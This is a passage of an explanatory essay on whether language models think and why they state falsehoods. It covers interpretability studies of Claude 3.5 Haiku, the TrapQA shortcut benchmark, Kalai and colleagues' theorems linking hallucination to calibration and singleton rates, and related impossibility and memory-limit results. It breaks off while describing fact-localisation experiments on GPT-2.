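"Statistics" can describe very different kinds of language models. The simplest to understand is the trigram model, which was dominant in the 1980s and 1990s and predicts each word from the previous two. Its builders count how often each word follows each pair of words in a large collection of text, and turn the counts into probabilities.

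Kalai and colleagues use two sentences to show where this fails. "She lost it and was completely out of" should continue with "her mind", and the same sentence beginning with "He" should continue with "his mind". When a trigram model has to choose, it can see only the words "out of", so it must give "her" the same probability in both cases. Call that probability q, and suppose that the only other option is "his". The model is wrong with probability 1 − q after "She" and with probability q after "He". If the two sentences are equally common, its error rate is

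(1 − q + q) / 2 = 1/2

whatever q is. More training text will change q, but it cannot bring the error rate down.

A counting model could look further back, but it would need to look at eight words to reach the pronoun. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 4 × 10³⁷ possible eight-word sequences. The language model OLMo-2 7B was trained on about 4 × 10¹² tokens in its main pretraining. A counting model trained on that much text would have no counts for nearly all of those sequences.

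Current models use a network design called the transformer, which keeps no such table. Bender, Gebru and colleagues acknowledged that older counting models usually worked with five words or fewer at a time, while transformers can stay on topic, and seem coherent, for paragraphs. They still applied to transformers an older criticism by the computer scientist Karen Spärck Jones, who mainly had counting models in mind.

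To get "her mind" right, the network must have some way of carrying information about the subject of the sentence forward to where it is needed, though this hardly proves that it thinks. The nickname doesn't describe how the network does this or what else it might be carrying.

### Tracing the steps inside a model

Lindsey and colleagues looked for such steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that their employer, Anthropic, released in October 2024. A single artificial neuron typically responds to many unrelated things, so they trained a more readable stand-in, which *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper on method, calls a "replacement model". It approximates part of the original network with 30 million features, only a few of which are active at any moment. A feature is a direction in the model's internal activity that researchers have linked to a recognisable concept. They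 label each feature by reading the passages that activate it most, so a feature whose passages are all about Texas is labelled a Texas feature.

For a given prompt, the researchers then calculate how strongly each active feature pushes other features, and the final output, up or down. They discard the weak links and group features with similar meanings. The resulting diagram describes the stand-in, so for the real model it is only a hypothesis. To test it, they turn a group of features down or up in the real model and check whether the output changes as the diagram predicts.

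The paper's opening example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". The diagram showed two steps rather than recall of an answer memorised from a similar sentence. Features for Dallas first activated features for Texas, though the word "Texas" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The Texas features then combined with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin".

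The interventions supported this. Turning down the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but barely affected the ones for naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals. Turning down the features for naming a capital made it produce words that were not capitals. The researchers then ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas, identified the California features, and substituted them for the Texas features while the model processed the original prompt. Haiku answered "Sacramento". A stored link from "Dallas" to "Austin" could not explain that answer, because the prompt still contained "Dallas".

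The second finding concerns rhyme. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Haiku wrote the second line. The researchers had expected to show that the model wrote word by word, without planning ahead, until it needed a rhyme.

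Those features affected the whole line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they inserted a feature for "green", taken from another poem, it wrote a sensible line ending in "green", which no longer rhymed. The same interventions had an effect only at the line break. The researchers also inserted the "rabbit" or "green" feature in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the matching word in 70% of cases. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", for example, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green."

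A language model outputs one token at a time, but its computation can involve words further ahead. In these poems, the model had candidates for a line's last word before it began the line, and those candidates partly determined earlier words such as "like".

A third result bears on whether models only recombine "sequences of linguistic forms". The researchers asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. All three prompts activated many of the same features for smallness and for opposites, while separate features tracked the language. When the researchers replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms from an English prompt, the model gave a suitable synonym in each language. Merely recombining strings would not require shared features for "petit" and its Chinese counterpart. English did have a privileged role, as something like the default output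 language.

These findings come from hand-picked successes. Lindsey and colleagues say that the method gives them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems. The stand-in does not explain attention, the part of the network that moves information from one token to another. It copies the original's attention patterns, so it can miss a step that works by changing which tokens the model attends to, as one did in the French prompt. Some interventions also work only at unnatural strengths. For the synonym swap, the researchers had to raise the new features to six times their usual level. Tracing even a prompt of a few dozen words takes a few hours of human work, while current models may write thousands of words before answering.

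Selected cases can still refute the claim that something never happens, but they cannot show how often it happens. The Dallas example should not be overstated either, because the diagram contained a direct link from Dallas to Austin alongside the two-step route, and both contributed to the correct answer.

### When the familiar answer is the wrong one

Shortcuts of that kind do harm when they favor a wrong answer. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy and colleagues argued that training on next-word prediction has a lasting effect on what models do well. Models of that time did better when the correct answer was likely text than when it was unlikely, even on tasks where likelihood should not have mattered.

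In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) set out to test this on newer models. In their main example, a user asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away. Many models recommend walking, which would leave the car at home. Hu and colleagues suggest that the short distance triggers a familiar association between short trips and walking, which outweighs the purpose of the trip.

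They describe the process with two hidden choices. The model first picks out a "key", a cue in the prompt such as "50 meters" or "car wash". It then retrieves a "task" that goes with the key, such as choosing a way to travel. For a prompt z, a wrong answer yₛ that the shortcut pair (kₛ, tₛ) leads to, and a right answer y* that the correct pair (k*, t*) leads to, their main result is

P(yₛ | z) / P(y* | z) ≳ [π(kₛ, tₛ) / π(k*, t*)] × [P(yₛ | z; kₛ, tₛ) / P(y* | z; k*, t*)] ≳ 1

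Here π is how common a pair was in the pretraining text, and ≳ means "at least roughly". The first fraction on the right compares how common the two pairs were. The second compares how reliably each pair produces its answer once the model has chosen that pair. If the shortcut was 20 times as common and each pair always produces its own answer, the wrong answer is about 20 times as likely as the right one, so the model is wrong about 95% of the time.

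The result depends on a very strong assumption. By Bayes' rule, the odds between the two keys after reading the prompt should be

P(kₛ | z) / P(k* | z) = [π(kₛ) / π(k*)] × [P(z | kₛ) / P(z | k*)]

The last fraction is the evidence from the prompt. Hu and colleagues set it to 1, assuming that after the prompt presents the two candidates, nothing else in it favours either one. They make the same assumption about the tasks. But if the prompt favoured the correct key by 100 to 1, a shortcut that was initially 20 times as likely as the correct key would end up only one-fifth as likely.

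They defend the assumption for cues that rarely appeared together in the training text, where the model had no chance to learn which matters more. They accept that the model can use the prompt to choose correctly when the cues did appear together. They also prove a weaker version, in which the prompt may raise or lower the weight of any route by up to a factor of B. The shortcut still outweighs the alternative if it was more than B² times as common (more than 9 times for B = 3, or 100 times for B = 10). Nobody has measured B for a real model.

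If the assumption were fully true, a model would be like the trigram model in the "out of" example, and its answer would stay the same even if the decisive detail in the prompt were replaced with its opposite. The experiments show that most current models do far better than that but still have a real weakness.

#### Similar scientists

The test set, called TrapQA, has two parts. For the first, Hu and colleagues collected profiles of 9,090 scientists with Wikipedia pages, removed the names, and kept the 0.01% of pairs whose profiles were most alike. For each pair, Google's Gemini wrote a description that broadly fits both scientists, followed by one fact that rules out one of them. After filtering, 2,925 questions remained.

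One question describes a theoretical physicist and mathematician who held the Josiah Willard Gibbs Lectureship and became a Foreign Member of the Royal Society, but never won the Nobel Prize in Physics. The options are Edward Witten and Albert Einstein. Einstein won the prize, so the answer is Witten. In separate conversations, the researchers also asked two yes-or-no questions, called probes, about whether each scientist had won the prize. Another version of the main question included both scientists' full profiles. None of the models could search the web.

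| Model and setting | Errors, names only | Errors, profiles supplied | Errors when both probes were right | Share of all errors made with both probes right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low thinking | 2.50% | 0.00% | 2.01% | 78.08% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high thinking | 3.15% | 0.00% | 2.59% | 80.43% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high thinking | 6.22% | 0.00% | 2.62% | 36.26% |
| GPT-5.2, high thinking | 10.26% | 0.00% | 6.25% | 53.00% |
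| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 10.56% | 0.00% | 6.04% | 45.31% |
| GPT-5.2, low thinking | 11.76% | 0.00% | 7.91% | 57.56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low thinking | 23.90% | 0.17% | 18.99% | 60.66% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, no reasoning | 37.23% | 3.38% | 34.46% | 55.10% |

(Gemini's low rates deserve some caution, because Gemini wrote the questions.)

When given the profiles, the models almost never chose the wrong candidate, so they can compare two candidates against a condition. They had trouble using the right fact when they had to recall it. Longer reasoning helped Claude and DeepSeek a great deal, GPT a little and Gemini not at all.

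In six of the eight settings, more than half of the errors came on questions where the model had answered both probes correctly. Hu and colleagues interpret these errors as failures to use knowledge the model had. But the probes may overstate that knowledge, because a model can guess the answer to a yes-or-no question. GPT-5.2 with high thinking got exactly one of the two probes right on 362 questions. If it knew one fact and guessed the other at random, it would have guessed correctly on about as many other questions, which could account for about 130 of its 159 errors with both probes right. That is a worst case, since models rarely answer such questions at random. For Gemini with low thinking, the same calculation accounts for only about 16 of 57 such errors. Failures to use a known fact therefore seem real, but they may be less common than the last column suggests.

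The evidence that frequency causes these failures is weaker. If models simply preferred names that appeared more often in their training data, they would err more when the wrong candidate was more famous. The researchers measured fame by Wikipedia page views, page length and external links, and found the opposite in every setting. Claude with low thinking erred on 17.40% of questions when the wrong scientist was more famous and on 34.19% when that scientist was not. A likely reason is that models have learned more about famous people, including the fact that rules them out. Models also erred more often when they missed the probe about the scientist they should have eliminated than when they missed the probe about the other scientist.

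Hu and colleagues conclude that the pull comes from specific associations, for example between a person and an award or a university. They may be right, but the companies do not publish their training text, so outsiders could not count the associations. Ten questions were answered wrongly in all eight settings, including one comparing the biochemist Jennifer Doudna with Frances Arnold in connection with an award. Either a shared association or a mistake in the answer key would explain such a result.

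#### Everyday choices

The second part has 500 questions like the one about the car wash. The researchers started from a large collection of human word associations, had GPT turn them into short scenarios with two options, and used Claude and their own checks to remove weak items. In one, a tester is waiting at a pad to check the brakes on a trailer, and the user asks whether to tow the trailer there or walk over without it. In another, a payroll department scans receipts while a toll agency will only give a refund for the original, and the question is which version to give payroll. (The answer is a copy.)

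Gemini got 3.6% of these wrong, GPT-5.2 8.8%, Claude 16.2% and DeepSeek without reasoning 36.4%. At least one of the four models failed on 211 of the 500 items. The wording is dense in places, and a person in a hurry might get some items wrong too. Still, missing knowledge cannot explain why a model would send someone to a brake test without the trailer. The prompt contained all the information needed, although the model had to work out why it mattered, whereas the scientists' profiles listed the deciding fact.

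By stricter definitions, such as the one Fan and colleagues use, many of these answers are reasoning errors rather than hallucinations. TrapQA also forces a choice between two options and leaves out invented facts, so it doesn't show how much of ordinary hallucination comes from shortcuts. Its results do suggest that a model can state a falsehood even when it has the relevant fact.

### What "thinking" would have to mean

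If thinking means forming intermediate results and combining them to reach an answer, then the model in the Dallas experiment was thinking, and the first step of the popular claim is false as a general statement. The car wash errors don't change this, because a person who answers "walk" has thought too quickly, and nobody would conclude that the person can't think.

Pavlick (2023), in *Symbols and grounding in large language models*, argues that evidence about such inner steps should decide the matter. Cognitive scientists distinguish performance, what a system does on a test, from competence, its underlying abilities. A model may pass a test through a trick or fail it for a superficial reason, so test scores alone cannot show whether it works like a human mind. In a famous paper, even critics of neural networks granted that a network could in principle carry out the rule-based operations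 they thought necessary for cognition. Whether networks learn to do so from word prediction remains open.

Some early evidence suggested that models compute, at least in part, with something like concepts. In one experiment that Pavlick describes, researchers changed a model's internal record of Pierre Curie's field to medicine, and the model's predictions about his professional achievements changed to match. Pavlick still considered the debate "anybody's game" in 2023. The tracing work on Haiku is the kind of evidence Pavlick was asking for, and it has moved the debate towards the view that models do use something like concepts.

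If thinking instead requires an intention to communicate, Bender and her co-authors have a better case. Sahlgren and Carlsson agree with them that a language model has no will of its own and produces output only when somebody prompts it. But they point out that if intent were the test of understanding, a simple scripted program that books restaurant tables would count as understanding language better than a model that does nearly as well as people at reading comprehension, because the program has a goal and can sort its users' replies by intention.

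A third meaning is conscious understanding, which no experiment described here measures. The classic argument that machines can't have it is John Searle's Chinese Room, from 1980. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows rules for answering Chinese messages with Chinese symbols. The answers convince people outside that the person knows Chinese, but the person understands none of them. Searle argued that programs only manipulate symbols by their form, that form is not enough for meaning, and that running a program is therefore not enough for understanding. In a 2015 interview, he still called the argument "obviously right".

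Loginov, Vasilyev and colleagues (2026), in *Peirce's revenge on the Chinese Room*, dispute that and extend their objection to the stochastic parrot. Ordinary conversation involves pointing to things, keeping track of time and responding to what is going on. They doubt that a room cut off from all that could sustain an unrestricted conversation, and if the room is connected to it, it is no longer obvious that nothing in the room understands. They conclude that neither argument shows that computation is insufficient for conscious understanding, but they do not try to show that it is sufficient.

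The opposing view, biological naturalism, holds that consciousness may depend on particular biological mechanisms as well as on how a system is organised. The philosopher Ned Block has recently returned to positions of this kind. In an older thought experiment, Block imagined a nation whose people pass messages to one another in a way that copies the organisation of a brain. Most people find it hard to believe that the nation would have experiences of its own. Loginov and colleagues reply that a theory can have surprising consequences and still be true.

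If the biological naturalists are right, models do not think in this third sense, and the first step of the popular claim is true. But that would do little to explain hallucination, because conscious people often get birthdays wrong and a model without any experience can correctly answer "Austin".

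## Why learning from text leads to false statements about isolated facts

A stranger's birthday is an arbitrary fact that no pattern predicts, so neither a person nor a language model can deduce it. Both have to get it from a source. This explains why a model may lack the right date, but not why it outputs a date anyway instead of "I don't know."

Kalai and colleagues trace hallucinations to pretraining. Their explanation doesn't depend on errors in the training text or weak reasoning, so it would apply even to a capable model trained only on true sentences. *Nature* published a revised version of the work in April 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026).

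### Writing statements and judging them

Kalai and colleagues explain false statements by comparing writing a statement with judging whether a statement is valid. They split the set of all plausible texts into V, the valid texts, and E, the texts that contain at least one falsehood. They assume that all the training text belongs to V. The model's error rate, err, is the probability that a text sampled from the model belongs to E.

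Any language model can be used to classify texts as valid or erroneous. The classifier labels a text valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of erroneous texts, and labels it an error otherwise. Its misclassification rate is measured on a test in which half the items come from the training distribution and half are errors picked at random. This rate is called err_iiv, where "iiv" stands for "is it valid?".

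The main theorem holds for any model and any error-free training distribution:

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

In words, a model that judges badly must also write badly, apart from two corrections. The ratio |V|/|E| is small for most factual questions, because there are far more ways to be wrong than to be right. A birthday has 364 wrong dates for one right date, leaving leap years aside. The other correction, δ, measures miscalibration:

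δ = |p̂(T) − p(T)|

T is the set of texts whose probability is above the threshold. p(T) is the share of real text that falls in T, and p̂(T) is the share of the model's output that does.

The proof treats the judge's two possible mistakes separately, accepting an error and rejecting a valid text. If the judge accepts an error, the model writes that error with probability above 1/|E|. That error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, so it adds more than twice as much to err as to err_iiv.

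Suppose the judge rejects a share b of the real text. Real text is half of the test, so these mistakes add b/2 to err_iiv. By the definition of δ, the model's own output must fall below the threshold with probability at least b − δ. Valid texts account for at most |V|/|E| of that probability, because there are at most |V| of them below the threshold and each has probability at most 1/|E|. The model's output is therefore an error with probability at least b − δ − |V|/|E|.

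Suppose a model's only task is to state one stranger's birthday, and it has no information about the date. It gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. This is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the judge rejects every date. Its only mistake is rejecting the true date, which makes up half the test, so err_iiv is 1/2. No date's probability exceeds the threshold, so δ is zero. The theorem then gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.73%. The true error rate is 364/365, which also rounds to 99.73%.

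A model that always writes "I don't know" makes no errors, because an admission of ignorance counts as valid. The bound allows this because it falls below zero when δ equals 1, as it does here: all of the model's output is above the threshold, but the real text, which states the date, is not. A model can therefore avoid errors on facts it hasn't learned, but only if δ is large.

### Why pretraining keeps miscalibration small

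Pretraining works against a large δ. To see why, take a trained model, multiply the probability of every text above the threshold by a number s, and rescale all the probabilities so that they add up to 1 again. The cross-entropy loss becomes

L(s) = L(1) − p(T) ln s + ln(1 − p̂(T) + s p̂(T))

At s = 1 the slope of this curve is p̂(T) − p(T), which has absolute value δ. Unless δ is zero, a small change in s would lower the loss, so the model has not reached a minimum.

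For example, suppose that 40% of real text clears the threshold but only 30% of the model's output does. Multiplying the probabilities of those texts by about 1.56, then rescaling all probabilities to sum to 1, raises the model's share to 40% and lowers the average loss by about 0.023. The model that always writes "I don't know" has an infinite loss because it gives the real text a probability of zero.

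The argument assumes that the network can make this kind of adjustment, which seems safe for a network with billions of parameters. A small δ is also a weak requirement, since a model that has learned nothing and gives every text the same probability has a δ of zero. Measurements of base models are consistent with the argument. GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning and less well afterwards.

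"Calibration" here means how closely the mix of texts a model produces matches real text, not whether the model's stated confidence is accurate, as in everyday use. A chatbot that abstained exactly when it lacked the answer, and was right on about 70% of the claims it made with 70% confidence, would be well calibrated in the everyday sense. It could still have a large δ, because people who write about birthdays on the web usually know them, so they rarely abstain. This is why the *Nature* article can say that an aligned model, which should not hallucinate, should be "poorly calibrated".

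### What facts that appear once reveal about facts that never appear

The theorem predicts many errors only when validity is hard to judge. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn from text, so a good model rarely misspells words. Arbitrary facts follow no such patterns. Kalai and colleagues prove a second theorem about these facts, which assumes that each question has one correct answer, drawn at random and independently of the others. Whenever a question comes up in the training text, the text gives either that answer or "I don't know".

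How often a model faces a question whose answer it never saw depends on the missing mass, the total probability of everything absent from the training data. Alan Turing found that this can be estimated from the data alone, as the share of observations that occurred exactly once. The statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953.

Suppose a birdwatcher logs 100 birds, and 20 of them belong to species that appear only once in the log. Turing's estimate is that the next bird has a 20% chance of belonging to a new species. The reasoning is that a bird picked at random from the log has a 20% chance of belonging to a species not found among the other 99.

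For a language model, the equivalent figure is the singleton rate, sr. It is the share of training examples whose question appears exactly once with an answer. If there are N training examples and every question has w possible wrong answers, the following holds with a probability of at least 99%:

err ≥ sr − 2/w − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The theorem also shows that a perfectly calibrated model can achieve

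err ≤ sr − sr/(w + 1) + 13/√N

Take birthdays, with 100 million training examples, a singleton rate of 20%, 364 wrong dates per person and perfect calibration. The two limits are then

lower: 0.2000 − 0.0055 − 0.0146 − 0 ≈ 0.180

upper: 0.2000 − 0.0005 + 0.0013 ≈ 0.201

A calibrated base model trained on this data will give false birthdays at least 18% of the time, whatever the learning algorithm. A simple algorithm can keep the rate to about 20%.

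The lower limit holds because the training data contains no information about the answers it leaves out. Those answers might as well be drawn at random after training, so no algorithm could learn them in advance. The upper limit comes from an algorithm that memorises every answer in the data. When the data doesn't contain the answer to a question, the algorithm outputs "I don't know" as often as the training text does for that question, and otherwise picks a date at random.

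The number of facts that appear once in the training data indicates how many others are missing from it, but those that appear once are not necessarily the ones the model gets wrong. The memorising algorithm recalls all of them perfectly, and it errs only on people whose birthdays never appeared.

The rate is also an average that weights each question by how often it comes up in the training text, so Einstein's birthday counts many times and a birthday mentioned only in a single obituary counts once. Somebody who mostly asks about obscure people would see a much higher error rate.

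The guarantee weakens with less data. In the birthday case, the lower limit drops to about 8% with one million examples, and with 10,000 it is negative and so rules nothing out. The limit is also negative for yes-or-no questions, where w is 1 and the subtracted term 2/w is therefore 2. Kalai and colleagues cover multiple-choice questions with a separate theorem.

Adding many examples of "I don't know" to the training text doesn't help much, and the theorem already allows for them. These examples reflect what their writers didn't know, so a model fitted to them learns how often people admit ignorance on a given question rather than which answers are missing from its own training data.

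The theory fits the fact that models rarely get country capitals wrong, since capitals appear so often in training text that their singleton rate is close to zero. It fits invented references less well. An academic paper usually turns up in several places, such as its author's web page, a CV and other papers' reference lists, so the singleton rate should be low, yet made-up references have been among the best-known hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues respond that their theorem gives only a minimum error rate, and suggest that neural networks are worse than databases at storing titles. That may be right, but then the singleton rate doesn't explain these hallucinations.

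Direct tests are difficult because companies rarely publish their training data. Kalai and colleagues report that experiments by Miao and Kearns largely confirm the predicted link between hallucination, the singleton rate and calibration. Those experiments used simple word-counting models and fine-tuned transformers rather than commercial chatbots, so they are better evidence for the mathematics than for its application to chatbots.

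### Other reasons why models make errors

The main theorem applies regardless of why valid text is hard to tell from invalid text, and Kalai and colleagues name four further causes. One is a poor model, which either can't represent the pattern, like a trigram model that uses only the previous two words, or could represent it but fits it badly. If even the best classifier based on this type of model misclassifies a large share of texts, then by the theorem, the model will also write many errors. Miscounting the letters in a word is also an example of a poor model's errors.

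Some questions have answers that are too hard to compute. For example, no practical program can decrypt a securely encrypted message without the key, even though a correct answer would be easy to check. The only valid reply a model can reliably give to such a question is "I don't know."

Unfamiliar prompts also cause errors. A model trained on many examples of the riddle about a pound of feathers and a pound of lead may still get an unusual version wrong, and a model trained on none may answer "lead". Finally, the training text contains mistakes, so a base model can repeat common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, though post-training reduces some of these errors.

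These causes need different remedies. More varied training text should help with unfamiliar prompts, and a better network should help with counting letters, but neither would give the model a birthday that nobody has published.

### What the argument assumes

Real training text contains many errors, but Kalai and colleagues assume it has none because this strengthens their conclusion. If a model must make errors even when trained only on true statements, a model also trained on false ones will probably make more.

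To simplify the calculation, the paper assumes that each question has one correct answer, written in one fixed way. It suggests that hallucinations would be more common when a fact can take several forms. It counts a longer answer, such as a biography, as an error if it contains at least one falsehood, so a biography with one wrong date is treated the same as one that is entirely invented.

The assumption that answers are completely random matters more, because few facts are that unpredictable. A person's first name gives some evidence about the decade of their birth, and their surname gives some about the country. A model that uses such clues will guess right more often than the theorem allows. For the day and month of birth, though, these clues are so weak that they would hardly change the result.

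The argument applies to any method of fitting a probability distribution to text, including one that produces a whole page at once. This counts against the popular idea that chatbots make things up because they write one word at a time.

It also refines the simpler explanation that training rewards plausible text whether or not it is true. If everything in the training distribution were true, a model that matched the distribution perfectly would never state a falsehood. But matching it perfectly would take an impractical amount of data. A real model has to generalise from a limited sample, and arbitrary facts follow no pattern that would let it do so.

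Of the capacities that the popular claim says models lack, only knowledge helps explain false statements about isolated facts. Neither perfect logic nor a perfect understanding of what the user wants would reveal a stranger's birthday. Missing knowledge isn't enough to produce a false statement, though, since a system that knows nothing can answer "I don't know" every time. The model makes a false statement when it lacks the fact and its training goal leads it to give an answer anyway.

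That goal applies only to the base model, and Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is inevitable only at that stage. To counter the claim that all language models must hallucinate, they describe a system that answers from a database and a calculator and otherwise replies "I don't know." It never hallucinates, but it can answer only a narrow range of questions. Post-training could in principle teach a broader model to say "I don't know" when it lacks an answer, and they attribute its failure to do so largely to tests that reward guessing.

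### Proofs that hallucination is inevitable

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli's *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024) argues that no language model can avoid hallucinating, whatever its training. It treats a language model as a computable function from questions to answers and uses a diagonal argument. The proof numbers all the models that some method could produce, and all the possible questions. It then defines a "truth" under which the correct answer to question 1 differs from model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 differs from model 2's, and so on. Every model therefore gets at least one question wrong, and a similar construction makes each of them wrong infinitely often.

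The proof allows the truth to be any computable function, including one built to defeat the models on the list, and nothing suggests that facts about birthdays or court cases are arranged that way. It also counts any mismatch with the correct answer as a hallucination, so replying "I don't know" to a question that has an answer is a hallucination under this definition but not under the usual one. The theorem shows that no computable model can answer every possible question correctly, but it doesn't rule out a model that never states a falsehood.

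*Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (Guo and Li, 2026) compares a 2025 impossibility proof by Karpowicz to results in voting theory, which show that no voting system can have every desirable property. Karpowicz treats a model's answer as the outcome of a contest between internal components that each hold part of the relevant knowledge, and proves that no way of combining these components can eliminate hallucination while keeping several other desirable properties, such as using all the relevant knowledge. The theorem does not rule out a truthful model that gives up one of those properties, for instance by withholding some of what it could have said.

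*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by counting. If facts have no structure, the number of examples needed to get them all right grows in proportion to the number of facts, and for millions of rare names and dates the total exceeds any feasible collection of text. The paper concludes that eliminating hallucination on open-ended questions would take "exponential data". But growth in proportion to the number of facts is linear, so this conclusion depends on the range of possible questions growing much faster than the text. The calculation also concerns getting every fact right, which is much harder than avoiding false statements.

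All three results show that a model can't be both complete and correct. Kalai and colleagues call it a common misconception that hallucinations are inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. This assumes that the model can distinguish facts it has learned from those it hasn't, and Guo and Li's theorem concerns what that ability requires.

### Why limited memory produces confident errors

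Guo and Li remove the problem of unseen facts by requiring a model only to recognise the facts it was trained on and reject every other plausible claim. A model with unlimited memory could do this perfectly by storing the list of facts. Guo and Li ask what the best possible model does when it has too little memory to store them all.

One might expect it to forget some facts or to become less sure of all of them. Under the usual logarithmic loss, which penalises confident mistakes most heavily, the best strategy turns out to be different. The model gives every true fact the same high confidence. It gives most false claims a confidence of zero, but it gives the remaining share, q, exactly the same high confidence as the facts. When facts are very rare among plausible claims, the memory required is

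bits per fact = log₂(1/q)

A door guard who has to recognise valid 13-digit pass numbers but has no room to store them in full could keep a short code calculated from each one. Valid numbers would always match their codes, but a few forged numbers would also match by coincidence. The guard's records don't distinguish those forgeries from valid numbers, so being stricter wouldn't help. Similarly, no confidence threshold can remove this kind of hallucination without removing the true facts too.

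Each extra bit stored per fact halves the share of false claims accepted as true. With 10 bits per fact, that share is 1 in 1,024. There are 10 trillion possible 13-digit numbers, so if 10,000 of them are valid, nearly 10 billion invalid ones would also be accepted. Storing the list of valid numbers exactly would take about 31 bits per number.

Guo and Li tested the prediction by training very small transformers on 15,145 random strings of 15 letters. As predicted, some false strings received the same high confidence scores as true ones, although the scores were more spread out than in the theory. In one model with about one parameter per fact, the scores carried about 12% more information than the theoretical minimum for its error rates. When the researchers put more weight on recalling true strings during training, the model also accepted more false ones.

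Researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B, a model with about two billion parameters, on 10,000 random 13-digit numbers and, separately, on 10,000 real ISBNs, the numbers that identify books. Over 12 runs, the results stayed within 14 to 22% of the theoretical minimum. Real ISBNs were no easier by this measure than random numbers, even though the model's pretraining data presumably included many ISBNs.

This setting is still far from a chatbot answering questions, and the strategy is optimal only for one particular loss. Guo and Li's formula for yes-or-no decisions shows how much the choice of loss matters. If a model has 10 bits per fact and is allowed to reject half of the true facts, the share of false claims it accepts can fall from 1 in 1,024 to about 1 in 4 million. A developer can therefore reduce hallucination by accepting more forgetting, though ordinary training doesn't favour that trade.

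It is also uncertain how much room a large model has for arbitrary facts. Guo and Li argue that these facts compete for space with grammar, reasoning and other structured knowledge, which lower the training loss more. They infer that the space left for such facts may be much smaller than one would expect from the number of parameters. If so, giving a model a database or search tool should help, because it would no longer have to store the facts in its parameters.

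### Saying something new

Calibration is central to the argument of Kalai and colleagues, but Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that giving it up is not enough to avoid hallucination. They define a model's innovation rate as the probability that it produces a statement absent from its training data. They assume that all the training data is true, so a model that hallucinates must innovate. They also show the converse, which is harder, that a model that innovates will almost certainly hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated.

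The argument that learning from text leads to false statements about isolated facts rests on two assumptions from *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, a 2024 paper by Kalai and Vempala. The first is that true statements are rare among plausible ones, and the second is that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. Das and Srivastava summarise the intuition as "scatter or spike". If the model scatters its probability over many unseen statements, most of it lands on falsehoods, because truths are rare. If it puts a spike of probability on one unseen statement, that statement is very probably false, because the data gives no reason to prefer it to the others.

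The theorem also gives a lower bound on how much the model hallucinates. Suppose that at most one in a million of the unseen statements could be true. Then, with 99% probability, at least 99.99% of the unseen statements the model produces are false. Training on more text doesn't remove the problem as long as the model keeps producing unseen statements.

To test this, Das and Srivastava trained simple word-counting models on 2,350 short customer reviews and had people and four language models judge whether each output could be a review. The innovation rate closely tracked the hallucination rate, but such judgments measure nonsense more than false statements of fact.

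The assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true suits birthdays, but it fails where a rule connects facts. A model that has never seen the statement that 2.345754 is less than 8.754 can still get it right by comparing the digits. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* that under this assumption a model could discover essentially nothing. They note that leading models have nevertheless contributed to a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem about polynomials.

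They replace the assumption with a "frontier" of unseen claims that the data makes plausible without settling them. If a claim that the model makes on this frontier has an average probability γ of being true, then

expected discoveries / expected hallucinations = γ / (1 − γ)

At γ = 0.5, the model makes one discovery for every hallucination, and at γ = 0.1 it makes one for every nine hallucinations. Staying close to what is already known improves the ratio but makes the discoveries less surprising.

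Uzunoglu and colleagues also tested whether training on facts seen only once makes models more likely to go beyond their data. They varied the share of such facts in the training sets of two families of open models, then had the models propose chemical formulas with given properties or changes to DNA sequences with given effects. The correct answers dated from after the models' original training data ended. Models trained on a larger share of facts seen once consistently found more correct answers, and the link weakened when repeated training made calibration worse. The experiment measured correct discoveries, so it supports a link between such facts and new statements in general better than it supports any particular rate of hallucination. It also suggests that preventing a model from saying anything absent from its training data would prevent true discoveries as well as false statements,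 such as wrong birthdays.

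## What models know about the world and how they recall it

The third step of the popular claim is that language models lack knowledge of the world. "Knowledge of the world" can mean at least four things, and a language model could have a lot of one kind and none of another. One kind is isolated facts, such as Dante's birthplace. Another is common sense about events, such as knowing that teachers buy laptops and not the other way around. A third is an internal model of how a domain fits together, like the mental street map that lets a taxi driver get around a closed road. A fourth is knowledge that comes from perception or action, such as knowing how heavy a pumpkin feels.

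### How a model recalls a fact

A language model stores what it retains from its training text in the same parameters that handle grammar and everything else, not in a table of facts it can consult. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for the parts of the network that matter when a model completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle".

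They ran GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters in 48 layers, three times on each sentence. In the first run, they recorded the model's internal activity. In the second, they added random noise to the tokens of the subject, "Space Needle", which made the right answer less likely. In the third, they kept the noise but restored the original activity at a single token in a single layer, and measured how much of the lost probability came back.

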